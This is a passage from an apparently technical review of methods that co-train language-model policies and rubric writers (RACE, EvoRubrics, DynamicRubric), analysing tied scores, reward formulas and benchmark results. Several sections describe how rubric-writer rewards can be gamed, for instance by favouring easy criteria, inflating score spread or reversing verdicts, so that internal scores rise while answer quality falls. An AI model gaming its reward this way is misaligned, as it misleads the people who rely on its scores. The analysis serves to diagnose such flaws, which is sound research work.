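Ties on this scale also occur without rubrics. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports identical scores in 28–45% of cases when a program marked mathematics answers right or wrong. Across 245 training runs, the share of ties early in training accounted for 62% of the variation in final accuracy. The runs also differed in model size, problem difficulty and group size, so the ties may not have caused the variation.

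### Two causes of a tie

Eight answers to a question can get the same score because the rubric is too coarse to tell them apart or because the answers really are alike. A coarse rubric needs sharper criteria, but if the answers are alike, sharper criteria can only pick out trivial differences. It is then better to leave the question alone or find a harder one.

Both causes occur in practice. In *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026), which trains models to operate phone apps, tied groups became concentrated near a perfect score as the policy became almost deterministic. *RuACT* (2026) found the opposite problem in medical answers, which could receive the same score even when they differed. When all eight answers passed a criterion, a second language model that graded them more finely still found differences in 71% of cases. Some of these will be noise, because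 any difference between its grades counted, but it found differences in only 29% of cases where all eight answers had failed.

Adding artificial scores to a tied group can't separate its answers. If someone adds a zero to eight perfect scores, every real answer gets the same advantage, 0.35. In *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026), the average test score fell from 36.6 with one added zero to 32.4 with eight. Adding artificial scores nevertheless gained He and colleagues 4 to 6 points in mathematics. Making all eight answers more likely is reasonable when a program has confirmed that they are correct, but if the scores come from a rubric that doesn't capture real differences between the answers, the worse ones become more likely too.

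### How RACE sorts answer groups

RACE uses the same models as EvoLM in the same roles. In each policy step, the model writes one rubric and eight answers for each of 64 questions. RACE then sorts the resulting groups in two stages.

In the first stage, a group of answers fails if the standard deviation of its scores is at most 0.03, or if at least 70% of its pairs of answers are tied. Groups that pass are used to train the policy as usual.

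In the second stage, RACE measures how much the answers vary within each group that failed. One measure is the number of distinct trigrams (runs of three words) in the eight answers divided by the total number. The other is the average distance between the answers' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. If both are low, RACE treats the answers as uniform and skips the group. Otherwise it attributes the failure to the rubric, keeps the group out of the policy update, and stores two of the answers for training the rubric writer.

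The next table works through three invented groups, assuming cut-offs of 0.20 for trigrams and 0.05 for distance.

| Request | Scores | Standard deviation | Tied pairs | Distinct trigrams | Distance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan a week of nut-free lunches | 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 | 0.17 | 7% | 0.85 | 0.22 | Train the policy |
| What is 15% of 80? | 1.0 eight times | 0 | 100% | 0.14 | 0.02 | Skip |
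| Write to my landlord asking for my deposit | 1.0 once, 0.9 seven times | 0.033 | 75% | 0.80 | 0.20 | Store for rubric training |

The deposit letters pass the test on standard deviation but fail the one on ties. Without the filter, the single letter with 1.0 would get an advantage of 2.65 because of one small difference that might be the judge's mistake. The filter guards against such mistakes, but it also ignores some groups in which one answer really was better.

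The published settings give the second stage a trigram cut-off of 0.05, not the 0.20 assumed here, and even identical answers would rarely score that low. Eight word-for-word copies of an answer have a ratio of 1/8, or 0.125, if no trigram recurs within the answer. To reach 0.05, only 40% of the trigrams within each copy could be distinct. With that cut-off, RACE would attribute nearly every tie to the rubric, including the tie on the 15%-of-80 question.

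The first stage also changes during training, as RACE adjusts both score cut-offs to set aside about 20% of groups. But groups with identical scores fail at any cut-off, and they made up 24.5% of the total. The adjustment should therefore keep loosening the cut-offs until only exact ties fail, and groups like the deposit letters are used to train the policy again.

If the system worked this way, most stored pairs would have come from exact ties, with no gap between their two scores. But in a diagnostic of the rubric phases, only 5% of pairs had a gap below 0.025. Either the diagnostic left out most of the exact ties, or RACE sorted them differently than its settings imply. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* does not report how many ties RACE attributed to the rubric and how many to uniform answers, so it is unclear how well RACE distinguished the two.

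RACE also looks only at total scores, which can differ even when most criteria do not separate the answers. In one of *RuACT*'s medical training runs, 61% of criteria got the same verdict on all eight answers. *Co-Evolving Policy and Rubric via Capability Awareness for Open-Ended Generation* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) therefore sorts criteria instead of groups of answers. The policy writes a second group of answers with the rubric in its prompt. If every answer in both groups meets a criterion, a rewriter makes it stricter, and if none does, the rewriter relaxes it. If answers meet it only when the policy can see the rubric, the criterion stays and the policy trains to meet it without the rubric. This distinguishes what the policy cannot yet do from what it can do but leaves out. It doesn't show whether answers that all meet a criterion are really alike.

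### When to switch

RACE counts a group as saturated if its scores have a high mean and a standard deviation of at most 0.06. It starts a rubric phase when a running average of the share of saturated groups reaches 40%. The phase ends when the writer's average reward over the last five steps is no more than 0.005 above its average over the five before.

These thresholds also adjust to keep phases near target lengths of about 25 policy steps and 12 rubric steps. Switching therefore depends partly on the scores and partly on a flexible schedule. A rubric phase needs at least ten steps before the two averages can be compared, so it can't end much earlier than its target. Policy phases shortened from an average of 27.0 steps in the first half of training to 21.4 in the second. The developers see this as a sign that a better policy saturates its rubrics sooner, but part of the change may come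 from the controller, which makes switching easier after phases that exceed the target.

### Keeping an old ranking

From a group that it blames on the rubric, RACE stores the answers with the highest and lowest scores, in that order. During a rubric phase, the model writes eight new rubrics for the question and the judge scores both stored answers under each. A rubric earns

reward = new gap / (old gap or 0.05, whichever is larger), limited to between −1 and 1

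Here a gap is the score of the answer stored as better minus the score of the other.

Suppose the deposit letter that scored 1.0 cites a law that does not exist, and the letter stored as worse, which scored 0.9, gives the correct legal deadline. The old gap between their scores is 0.1.

| New rubric | Letter stored as better | Letter stored as worse | New gap | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives credit for any legal citation | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 1 |
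| Checks mainly for politeness | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Requires the correct deadline | 0.40 | 0.80 | −0.40 | −1 |

The rubric that corrects the mistake gets the lowest possible reward, and the one that repeats it gets the highest. The writer then produces more rubrics that give credit for any citation. These rubrics are used to score later answers, and the new stored pairs reflect the same preference.

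Mistakes of this kind could be common. With the same small judge, EvoLM's rubrics ranked pairs of health answers not much better than chance, and RACE picks groups in which the scores are especially close. When two scores are equal, a fixed tie-breaking rule decides which answer counts as better. These arbitrary rankings should roughly cancel out over many questions, since the model samples its answers in no particular order, but a bias in the old rubric, such as giving higher scores to answers with citations, does not.

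The scale of the reward also weakens the pressure to improve. A new rubric gets the maximum reward once it matches the old gap, provided that gap was at least 0.05. In the example, a gap of 0.20 therefore gets no more reward than a gap of 0.10. In the developers' diagnostic, only 12% of rewards were at either limit, so most new rubrics separated the stored answers less than the old rubric had, or by less than 0.05. Some of this shortfall is expected, because choosing the highest and lowest of eight scores also selects for the judge's errors, which a second scoring is unlikely to repeat.

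Dropping the stored order and rewarding any difference in scores would probably be worse. *RuACT* splits a criterion that every answer passes into finer ones and keeps those that some answers fail. Adding these raised the share of answer pairs with different scores from 66% to 89%, and agreement with an independent judge from 57.7% to 60.8%. Shuffling the finer criteria left 90% of pairs with different scores but lowered agreement to 53.6%.

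The earlier *CREAM* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2024) handles conflicting rankings more cautiously. It compares how the current model and its predecessor rank the same answers. Where they disagree, training puts less confidence in the preferred order, on the grounds that answers of similar quality are hard to rank. RACE could similarly give less weight to a pair when most of the eight new rubrics reverse it. Disagreement does not prove that the old order was wrong, but it is a poor reason to penalise every rubric that departs from that order.

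Unlike EvoLM's temporal contrast, the stored order at least does not assume that later answers are better.

### Results on eight tests

After 500 policy updates, RACE averaged 73.0 on eight tests, compared with 71.3 for EvoLM and 71.0 for a policy trained on GPT-4.1's rubrics. It used fewer rubric updates than EvoLM, 200 rather than 500. The developers ran RACE three times but do not report how much its scores varied, and they took the figures for the other methods from earlier reports.

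RACE beat EvoLM on all eight tests, but by only 0.1 points on GSM8K and 0.2 on the coding test MBPP+. More than half of the total gain came from PopQA (3.3 points) and BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks (4.7 points). The eight tests leave out four of the twelve in EvoLM's main table, including HumanEval+, where EvoLM did particularly well, and AlpacaEval, the only open-ended one. The developers report a third omitted test, IFEval, separately, and RACE led their re-run of EvoLM on it by 0.6 points.

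The margin also depends on which version of EvoLM is the baseline. In Li and colleagues' ablations, a run that compared answers 100 to 300 steps apart averages 72.2 on the same eight tests, which cuts RACE's lead to 0.8 points. Choosing the best of many runs favors EvoLM, but RACE is also sensitive to its settings. Its average fell to 71.4 when the developers shortened the target phases to 10 and 5 steps, and also when they lowered the target share of groups set aside to 10%. The second change lowered its BBH score from 72.3 to 63.8. Since one setting can move BBH by 8.5 points, judging the 4.7-point gain on that test requires a measure of variation between runs.

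The next table shows what happened when the developers removed or replaced parts of the system.

| Version | RewardBench 2 | Average of eight tests |
|---|---|---|
| Full RACE | 49.2 | 73.0 |
| Policy trained on every group | 48.7 | 70.8 |
| Rubric writer trained on uniformly sampled data | 47.9 | 71.4 |
| Filter for tied groups only | 45.1 | 70.9 |
| Phases of random length | 45.3 | 71.4 |
| Fixed 50-step phases, groups still sorted | 44.3 | 71.3 |
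| Score and switching thresholds held constant | 47.1 | 72.1 |

Sorting the groups while keeping fixed phases gave 71.3, the same as EvoLM, so sorting alone seems to have added nothing. Switching by events without filtering the policy's groups did no better. The parts may only work together, or the full system's score may be partly due to luck and tuning, and the results in the table don't distinguish between these explanations.

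The rubrics themselves probably did improve. On RewardBench 2, RACE scored 49.2 and EvoLM 46.0 with the small judge, and 65.7 and 63.4 with GPT-5.4 as judge. On JudgeBench, RACE's developers report an average of 35.0 for RACE and 32.2 for EvoLM, but Li and colleagues had published 44.4 for EvoLM with the same judge, so RACE's lead there may reflect a weak re-run of EvoLM.

### The ties that remain

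With RACE, identical scores still occurred in 24.5% of the 32,653 groups the developers examined. The share was 24.2% near step 50 and 22.4% near step 700. The average standard deviation of scores within groups fell from 0.073 to 0.064, so the scores were still slowly converging.

The fixed-schedule run ended with 44% ties after the same number of policy updates. RACE's apparently large improvement over that figure rests on one checkpoint with 100 prompts. Up to step 800, the fixed schedule had produced 27–32% ties, not far above RACE's 22–29%.

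In 95.5% of RACE's tied groups, every answer scored at least 0.8. The developers conclude that the policy had outgrown its rubrics, but answers that were equally good would also get high, tied scores. Having people compare the answers in a sample of tied groups would show how many of those ties a better rubric could break.

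## Training the rubric writer and the policy at every step: EvoRubrics

RACE delays training the rubric writer until many answer groups have nearly identical high scores. *EvoRubrics* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead trains the writer and the policy at every step, using the same set of scores for both.

EvoRubrics starts from Qwen3 with 4 or 8 billion parameters. It gives the rubric writer and the policy separate adapters, each a small set of extra weights equal to about 0.5% of the model, whereas EvoRubric trains one set of weights for both roles. Reinforcement learning changes only the adapters, so an update to the writer doesn't directly alter the policy's answers. Before reinforcement learning, the models learned to imitate answers from DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model. They then trained on 4,000 questions from HealthBench, which has physician-written rubrics. DeepSeek-V3.2,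 a much larger frozen model, judged the answers in both training and the final tests.

### Sixteen scores for each question

For each question, the policy writes four answers, and the rubric writer, which sees only the question, writes four rubrics. Each rubric has nine to eleven criteria worth between −10 and 10 points. An answer's score is the points it collects divided by the sum of the positive points. The judge scores every answer under every rubric, as in this invented example.

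| | Rubric A | Rubric B | Rubric C | Rubric D | Answer's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.65 |
| Answer 2 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.60 |
| Answer 3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| Answer 4 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.55 |
| Standard deviation | 0.22 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.22 | |

An answer's reward is the average of its row. Rubrics A and D rank the answers in opposite orders and cancel out, and B gives every answer the same score, so the differences in reward come only from C. GRPO turns the four rewards into advantages of 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. EvoRubric would exclude D for disagreeing with the other rubrics, but EvoRubrics keeps every rubric, and those whose scores vary most between answers have the most influence on the average.

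The writer's reward has four equally weighted parts.

| Part | How the system measures it |
|---|---|
| Spread | Standard deviation of the rubric's four scores |
| Variety | Half the average distance in meaning between the rubric's criteria |
| Similarity | The judge's rating of how closely the rubric matches the physicians' rubric, from 0 to 10, divided by 10 |
| Improvement | The policy revises each answer with the rubric in its prompt, and the system measures the average gain under the physicians' rubric |

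Rubrics A and D earn the same reward for spread, because spread doesn't depend on which answers score higher. The rewards for similarity and improvement therefore have to favor rubrics that score better answers higher. They can also outweigh spread fairly easily. Two extra points on the judge's ten-point similarity scale add almost as much reward as the difference in spread between A and B.

Ding and colleagues call the process adversarial, but the writer, unlike an opponent in a game, earns nothing for lowering the policy's scores. It can, however, inflate the spread of scores by keeping the rubric's total of positive points small. Suppose two of four otherwise identical answers contain an error worth −10 points. If the rubric has 50 positive points in total, the error lowers a score by 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.1. With only 5 positive points, the error lowers a score by 2 and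 the standard deviation is 1.0. The paper does not examine whether the writer learned to do this. The two rubrics it prints have 32 and 40 positive points, so neither shows signs of it.

### Results with expert rubrics as an anchor

Ding and colleagues ran each experiment once. HealthBench Hard has 1,000 difficult questions that they kept out of training. RaR-Medicine comes from the medical questions that Gunjal and colleagues assembled, with rubrics that a language model wrote. MT-Bench has 80 two-round conversations, which a model scores from 1 to 10. FollowBench tests how well models follow instructions with several constraints, and its strict score counts an instruction only if the answer meets every constraint. The first two columns show the percentage of available points.

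| Model and training | HealthBench Hard | RaR-Medicine | MT-Bench, round 1 | MT-Bench, round 2 | FollowBench, strict (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, original | 22.5 | 56.0 | 7.82 | 6.82 | 47.8 |
| 4B, fine-tuned | 23.8 | 45.7 | 7.50 | 6.44 | 38.8 |
| 4B, fixed expert rubrics | 27.8 | 42.2 | 6.04 | 4.01 | 32.5 |
| 4B, EvoRubrics | 36.6 | 60.5 | 7.74 | 7.11 | 53.9 |
| 8B, original | 25.9 | 60.5 | 8.04 | 7.04 | 23.9 |
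| 8B, fine-tuned | 34.3 | 56.5 | 7.96 | 7.43 | 59.3 |
| 8B, fixed expert rubrics | 38.3 | 57.3 | 7.25 | 6.63 | 58.3 |
| 8B, EvoRubrics | 42.3 | 61.7 | 7.48 | 7.05 | 63.0 |

The gains on HealthBench Hard are large. The trained 4B model passed DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a far larger model that scored 33.0. But on RaR-Medicine, the 4B model scored 60.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 75.0, so the small model had not caught up in medicine generally. Training raised the 8B model's RaR-Medicine score by only 1.2 points. Some of the progress on HealthBench Hard may therefore be specific to the kind of rubric used there, which the rubric writer's reward also favours.

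The 8B model's apparent jump on FollowBench may also be misleading. Before any training, it scored half what the 4B model did, which suggests a problem with the format or length of its answers. EvoRubrics gained 3.7 points over the fine-tuned version.

The comparison with OnlineRubrics is less informative because Ding and colleagues' version differs from the published algorithm. Their version collects new criteria in a growing pool, whereas the published algorithm starts each step with an empty list. This change may explain why the 4B model fell to 8.0 on HealthBench Hard, far below its fine-tuned starting point.

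The runs also used different amounts of data and computation per step. With the 8B model, 500 steps took 60.5 hours with EvoRubrics and 33.9 hours with fixed expert rubrics. EvoRubrics handles four questions per step and the other methods handle eight, so its 500 steps cover half the training set. If it completed the full pass listed in the settings, it needed 1,000 steps and about 3.6 times as long as training on the expert rubrics.

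The rubrics printed in the paper are worse than the test results suggest. One rubric, for a request about urgent warning signs in severe throat swelling, takes 7 points off an answer that lists signs such as stridor (noisy breathing from a narrowed airway) and 6 points off one that gives clear instructions on when to seek emergency care. Both criteria should apparently add points instead. An answer that met all four positive criteria would lose 13 of its 32 points for also including this information, lowering its score from 1.0 to 0.59.

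The other request was for references from systematic reviews on diets for children with ADHD. The first ten criteria have the same point values, in the same order, as the ten in the worked example from the writer's prompt, and several just replace medication with diet. One penalises any suggestion that online sources are enough for gathering references. Only the eleventh criterion, worth 10 of the 40 positive points, concerns how to find systematic reviews. The reward for variety would not discourage this copying, since the criteria in the prompt's example already cover different topics.

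### Removing the expert rubrics

In another run, Ding and colleagues trained the 4B model without the physicians' rubrics, so the writer's reward no longer included similarity to them. For the improvement part of the reward, the policy still revised its answers with the writer's rubric in its prompt, but the system now measured the gain under that same rubric. The next table shows results for the original model, after fine-tuning, and at the end of this training.

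| Test | Original | Fine-tuned | After unanchored training |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Hard | 22.5 | 23.8 | 34.0 |
| RaR-Medicine | 56.0 | 45.7 | 41.7 |
| MT-Bench, round 1 | 7.82 | 7.50 | 6.55 |
| MT-Bench, round 2 | 6.82 | 6.44 | 4.84 |
| FollowBench, strict | 47.8 | 38.8 | 34.5 |

Ding and colleagues describe the result as "meaningful gains", which is accurate only for HealthBench. On the other three benchmarks, including the second medical one, the model ended below both its original scores and its scores after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning caused most of the drop on RaR-Medicine and FollowBench, while most of the drop in the second round of MT-Bench came during unanchored training.

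They also describe this version as having no external supervision. It used no expert rubrics, but it relied on answers from DeepSeek-R1 for fine-tuning and on DeepSeek-V3.2 as judge. The writer's prompt also included a worked example and HealthBench's five categories of quality.

Ding and colleagues think the criteria drifted towards safety, which the medical training data emphasise. Their evidence comes from RubricBench, a set of 1,147 pairs of answers with human preferences, on which they measured how often a judge using the writer's rubrics chose the preferred answer. On the safety pairs, accuracy was 28.8% with the original model as writer, 35.0% with the anchored writer and 53.8% with the unanchored one.

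But the fine-tuned model had already reached 57.5% on those pairs, so the change probably happened before co-evolution began. The safety scores are consistent with a subset of only 80 pairs, which would make the difference between the fine-tuned and unanchored writers three pairs. Accuracy on such pairs also doesn't measure how many criteria concern safety. Across all of RubricBench, the unanchored writer reached 51.0% and the anchored one 51.9%. Guessing would give about 50%, with a standard error of 1.5 points, so neither writer clearly beat chance.

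### A frozen writer beats fixed expert rubrics

Training on fixed expert rubrics caused similar losses outside HealthBench, so the losses alone do not show that evolving criteria did harm. A better comparison is with a writer that produces new rubrics for each question but is never trained. Ding and colleagues included this version in their ablation of the writer's reward, because removing all four parts of the reward freezes the writer.

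The frozen version appears to be the last of the five reduced versions in the ablation table. It scores 29.1 on HealthBench Hard, 51.4 on RaR-Medicine, 7.49 in the first round of MT-Bench and 49.9 on FollowBench. All five reduced versions beat fixed expert rubrics on all four benchmarks, even though HealthBench Hard uses physicians' rubrics for scoring.

Ding and colleagues suggest that a policy learns more easily from rubrics written by its own base model. EvoRubrics also averages the scores from four rubrics, or about forty criteria, which may explain the result because it separates answers more finely and evens out some of the judge's mistakes. Training with one sampled rubric per question, or with four from an unrelated model, would help decide between these explanations. Outdated rubrics are a less likely cause because the settings specify a single pass through the data, so the policy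 should have been scored against each question's expert rubric only once.

A frozen writer had a much smaller advantage in EvoRubric, where Guan and colleagues found that its criteria added little to fixed rubrics. Those fixed rubrics came from the policy's own base model. If sharing a base model is what helps, both versions had that benefit, which would explain the small difference. But the two systems differ in too many other ways for the comparison to confirm this.

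Compared with the frozen writer, unanchored training raised HealthBench Hard by 4.9 points but lowered RaR-Medicine by 9.7, FollowBench by 15.4 and the first round of MT-Bench by 0.94. All five reduced versions scored higher than the unanchored version on those last three tests. Anchored training beat the frozen writer on all four. Training the writer therefore seems to have helped when expert rubrics guided it and to have done more harm than good otherwise. The gaps are wide, but a single bad run could also produce them.

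### Why the writer's own rubric favours easy criteria

The unanchored reward is higher for criteria that the policy neglects at first but can meet as soon as it reads them. Suppose a parent asks how much paracetamol to give a feverish child, and the rubric has three equally weighted criteria.

| Criterion | Answers that meet it at first | After revision | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
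| Gives the correct dose for the child's weight | 40% | 45% | 5 |
| Ends by advising the parent to see a doctor | 20% | 100% | 80 |
| Uses the parent's language | 100% | 100% | 0 |

The advice to see a doctor contributes sixteen times as much to the writer's reward as the correct dose does. Any model can add that advice, but a model that doesn't know the correct dose gains little from a criterion that requires it. The writer could state the dose in the criterion, but a wrong dose might add as much to the writer's reward as the right one, because the policy can copy either.

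Once the policy always advises seeing a doctor, that criterion no longer produces a gain, and the rubric writer has to find another easy omission. The criteria may keep changing this way without becoming harder. When physicians' rubrics are the reference, a revision earns credit only for improvements that count under those rubrics. The writer could still earn credit for a criterion that requires recommending a doctor's visit whenever a physician's rubric included the same requirement, but not for requirements it invented.

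This follows from the reward's formula, but Ding and colleagues do not report how difficult the unanchored criteria were. Chen, Song and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled test of a related incentive in *DecoEvo*. They kept the model's weights fixed and revised two sets of written instructions, one for answering questions and one for writing rubrics. In one version, the system kept a revision of the rubric instructions only if the current answers scored higher under the resulting rubrics.

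Over five runs with GPT-4o, that version averaged 40.3 on HealthBench, compared with 41.7 with the original rubric instructions and 40.9 with no optimisation. Across three models and five benchmarks, it scored below the version with fixed rubric instructions in 13 of 15 cases.

The criteria also moved away from those of experts. On HealthBench, the generated rubrics covered 32.1% of expert criteria, compared with 37.8% for the fixed instructions, and 47.5% of the generated criteria matched an expert one, compared with 54.2%. Both shares were lower, so a change in rubric length alone does not explain the difference.

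DecoEvo itself proposed revisions in the same way but used a different test to decide which to keep. It checked whether the rubrics covered more of what a question required, and whether they separated answers with nearly equal scores in the same order as a model that ranked them without seeing the rubric. With this test, the HealthBench score rose to 45.3, so the choice of which revisions to keep mattered a great deal.

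Chen and colleagues tested a rule that rewards high scores, so it favours criteria that every answer already meets. In EvoRubrics, such criteria get no reward for improvement. But both this rule and unanchored EvoRubrics favour criteria the current model can easily satisfy over those it cannot yet meet.

### Progress that internal scores cannot show

In the DecoEvo runs that selected rubrics by how the current answers scored, the internal score was still 89.1 out of 100 at the last checkpoint, although the official HealthBench score had peaked and then fallen. Researchers who evolve competing computer programs met this problem in the 1990s. If simulated predators and prey both become faster, or both become slower, the predators may go on catching half the prey. The researchers named this the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running to stay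 in the same place.

Rubric scores have the same ambiguity once the criteria change. The average score may rise even as the answers get worse, if the criteria get easier fast enough.

In 1995, Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller proposed testing the best individual of each generation against opponents from earlier generations. The equivalent for rubrics is to take answers and rubrics from many points in training and score every answer under every rubric. Scores under the same rubric can then be compared, as they could when Kim and colleagues rescored their essays under old and new rubrics.

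Progress against old opponents does not guarantee progress against new ones. Simione and Nolfi (2019) distinguish local progress, against current competitors, from historical progress, against earlier ones, and global progress, against new ones. For a policy, a benchmark unrelated to its training serves as a new competitor. The anchored 4B model improved on most such benchmarks. The unanchored model improved on HealthBench Hard but not on other benchmarks.

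In 2001, Richard Watson and Jordan Pollack studied further problems with a deliberately simple model, in which the competitors were little more than numbers and their true quality was always visible. One problem was disengagement, where one side becomes so strong that every contest ends the same way and neither side gets any information about how to improve.

Rubric studies have observed disengagement as groups of tied answers, usually because every answer scores near the maximum, as in RACE. The reward for spread in EvoRubrics counters this only while at least one of the four rubrics separates the answers. If none does, all four earn zero for spread, and the rubric writer learns only from the other parts of its reward. Ding and colleagues do not report how often this happened.

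Competitors can also specialise in beating their current opponents and lose more general abilities. The unanchored model's results fit this pattern, but training on medical questions alone could also explain its losses outside HealthBench, because the model trained on fixed expert rubrics lost about as much there without any co-evolution.

Cycling, in which competitors repeatedly abandon and rediscover similar strategies, is the most common outcome in the experiments that Simione and Nolfi reviewed. In rubric training, a criterion that rewards advice to see a doctor could disappear from the rubrics once every answer included that advice. The policy might then stop giving the advice, which would make the criterion useful again.

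None of the rubric studies described so far reports a full cycle. This may be because policies keep habits that are no longer rewarded, as Tian and colleagues' video-script model did, or because the runs are too short for a cycle to appear. A rubric writer's return to an old criterion would also be easy to miss on a training curve. Detecting it would take a much longer run with the kind of cross-testing that Cliff and Miller proposed.

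## Writing criteria after seeing the answers: DynamicRubric

In DynamicRubric, a system from Tsinghua University and Tencent, the rubric writer reads the policy's answers before it writes the criteria. The writers in EvoLM, RACE and EvoRubrics see only the question, so they have to guess which criteria will separate the answers. Wang, Su and colleagues (2026) tested DynamicRubric on small open models and then used it to train a model for WeChat's search engine, as they report in *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric*.

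The policy writes eight answers to a prompt. The rubric writer reads all eight and writes yes-or-no criteria, each with a weight from 1 to 5. A frozen judge checks every answer against every criterion, and an answer's score is the share of the total weight it earns. The next group of answers gets an entirely new rubric. OnlineRubrics and EvoRubric also find criteria by comparing answers, but they add them to a permanent base, which DynamicRubric lacks.

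DynamicRubric instructs the rubric writer to turn details from the answers into broader qualities rather than copy them, to leave out formatting unless the user asked for it, and to avoid criteria that take outside knowledge to check. EvoLM's prompt, by contrast, suggested putting the expected answer in the rubric. DynamicRubric's approach keeps false facts out of the criteria, but a fluent answer with a wrong fact may then score no lower for it.

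One published example is a multiple-choice question about the angular momentum of Hurricane Florence. The untrained Qwen3-8B wrote four broad criteria, such as using the correct formula and staying on topic. Both answers being compared met all four and tied at 15 points. After two rounds of training, the model's rubric gave 53 points to the answer marked as better in the benchmark and 24 to the other.

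Wang and colleagues blame the weaker answer's error on an implausibly fast rotation. Yet none of the eight criteria they print tests whether the speed is plausible. Most check whether the answer states its values, mentions wind speed or pressure, or treats the storm as a disk, as the preferred answer did. The rubric gave the right answer the higher score here, but a wrong answer laid out the same way could have scored just as well.

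### Why the score gap matters

A policy gives every possible answer some probability, so its expected score is

expected score = p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + p₃s₃ + …

where p is an answer's probability and s its score. Suppose training moves a little probability, ε, from answer B to answer A. A's term grows by ε times A's score, B's term shrinks by ε times B's score, and the other terms stay the same:

change in expected score = ε × (score of A − score of B)

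The gain per unit of probability therefore equals the gap between the two scores. If A scores 0.8 and B scores 0.6, moving 10 percentage points of probability from B to A adds 0.02. If both score 0.8, moving probability between them adds nothing, even if A is much better than B.

The gain is in the judge's score, so if B is really better, the same move raises the score but makes the policy worse. The identity also treats the scores as fixed. In DynamicRubric they are fixed only within one group, because different answers would have led to a different rubric.

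A related proof in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that training is slow when a reward has low variance over the policy's answers, even if the reward ranks every pair of answers correctly. This variance is half the average squared difference between the rewards of two answers drawn from the policy. A thousandfold drop in it raises the paper's lower bound on training time tenfold. The paper also shows that the same reward can have high variance for one policy and low variance for another, which is an argument for adapting a rubric to the policy it scores.

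GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's scores, so wide gaps between scores are less useful in themselves. A more discriminating rubric helps mainly by breaking ties and by making real differences larger than the judge's random errors.

### Two levels of training

Wang and colleagues treat the rubric writer and the frozen judge together as an evaluator, and they train only the writer. Each round t has two steps:

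writer t = the writer with the highest reward on answers from policy t − 1

policy t = the policy with the highest average score under writer t

In practice, each step runs a limited amount of GRPO training rather than searching for the best model. While the policy trains, the writer's weights stay fixed, but the writer still produces a new rubric for every group of answers.

Wang and colleagues call this arrangement bilevel, but the writer's reward depends on answers from the previous policy. As in MPO's rewriting of prompts, nobody measures the next policy before judging whether the writer improved.

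### A reward that ignores direction

The first part of the writer's reward measures discrimination. For each criterion, it multiplies the share of answers that pass by the share that fail. The next table shows three criteria for four invented answers about an allergy medicine.

| Criterion | Answers that pass | Pass rate × failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Uses bullet points | 2 of 4 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 |
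| Gives the correct dose | 3 of 4 | 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875 |
| Says the medicine can cause drowsiness | 4 of 4 | 1 × 0 = 0 |

The product is the variance of a yes-or-no verdict and is proportional to the number of pairs that the criterion separates. Bullet points separate four of the six pairs and the correct dose separates three. The reward for the whole rubric is the average of these products, weighted by each criterion's weight.

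The criterion about bullet points thus earns more than the one about the correct dose. The writer's instructions discourage both, the first because it concerns format and the second because checking it requires outside knowledge. But the formula counts only passes and failures.

A more serious problem is that the product stays the same if every verdict is reversed, even though each criterion then rewards the opposite of what it did before. A pass rate of 0.75 becomes 0.25, and the product is still 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. If the rubric gives the correct dose a weight of 3 and bullet points a weight of 1, reversing the verdicts rewards a wrong dose with a weight of 3 and the absence of bullet points with a weight of 1.

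| Answer | Correct dose | Bullet points | Score | Score after reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| B | yes | no | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| C | yes | no | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| D | no | yes | 0.25 | 0.75 |

The discrimination reward is 0.203 in both cases, even though D, the only answer with the wrong dose, has moved from last place to first. GRPO would now push the policy towards D. The standard deviation that EvoRubrics rewards can't detect this kind of error either.

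A language model is unlikely to write "gives the wrong dose" as a criterion. It could more easily write one that rewards a trait that happens to be common in the worse answers, such as a confident tone, and the formula would give it an equally high reward.

### Testing the rubric on ranked answers

Wang and colleagues added a second reward so that the criteria would favor better answers. Each training prompt has a separate set of answers that are already ranked. The writer sees only the policy's fresh answers and writes its rubric for them. The judge then applies the same rubric to the ranked answers, and the writer gets a higher reward the more closely the scores match the known ranking.

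The reward follows the Bradley–Terry model, which EvoLM's derivation also uses. In the model's usual form, a rubric that puts the better of two ranked answers ahead by 0.75 gets a reward of log 0.68, or −0.39. The reversed rubric puts the same answer behind by 0.75 and gets log 0.32, or −1.14. The ranked answers therefore distinguish two rubrics that the discrimination reward scores equally.

The system computes an advantage for each reward separately and adds the two. This stops the reward with the larger numerical range from dominating.

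Wang and colleagues also prove a lower bound on how far the evaluator separates the policy's answers in the right direction. The bound rises with both rewards. But they assume rather than show that doing well on the ranked answers limits the errors on the fresh ones. For example, a rubric could order the ranked answers correctly by their accuracy but separate the fresh ones by their tone.

### Where the rankings come from

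The ranked answers come from Nectar, a public dataset from 2023. The answers came from GPT-4, two versions of GPT-3.5, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, and GPT-4 ranked the answers to each prompt once. According to The Decoder's *Starling-7B is a compact but capable LLM trained with AI feedback*, Nectar has 183,000 prompts with seven answers each, and its makers corrected for GPT-4's habit of favouring the answers it sees first. They also warned that people's preferences may differ from GPT-4's.

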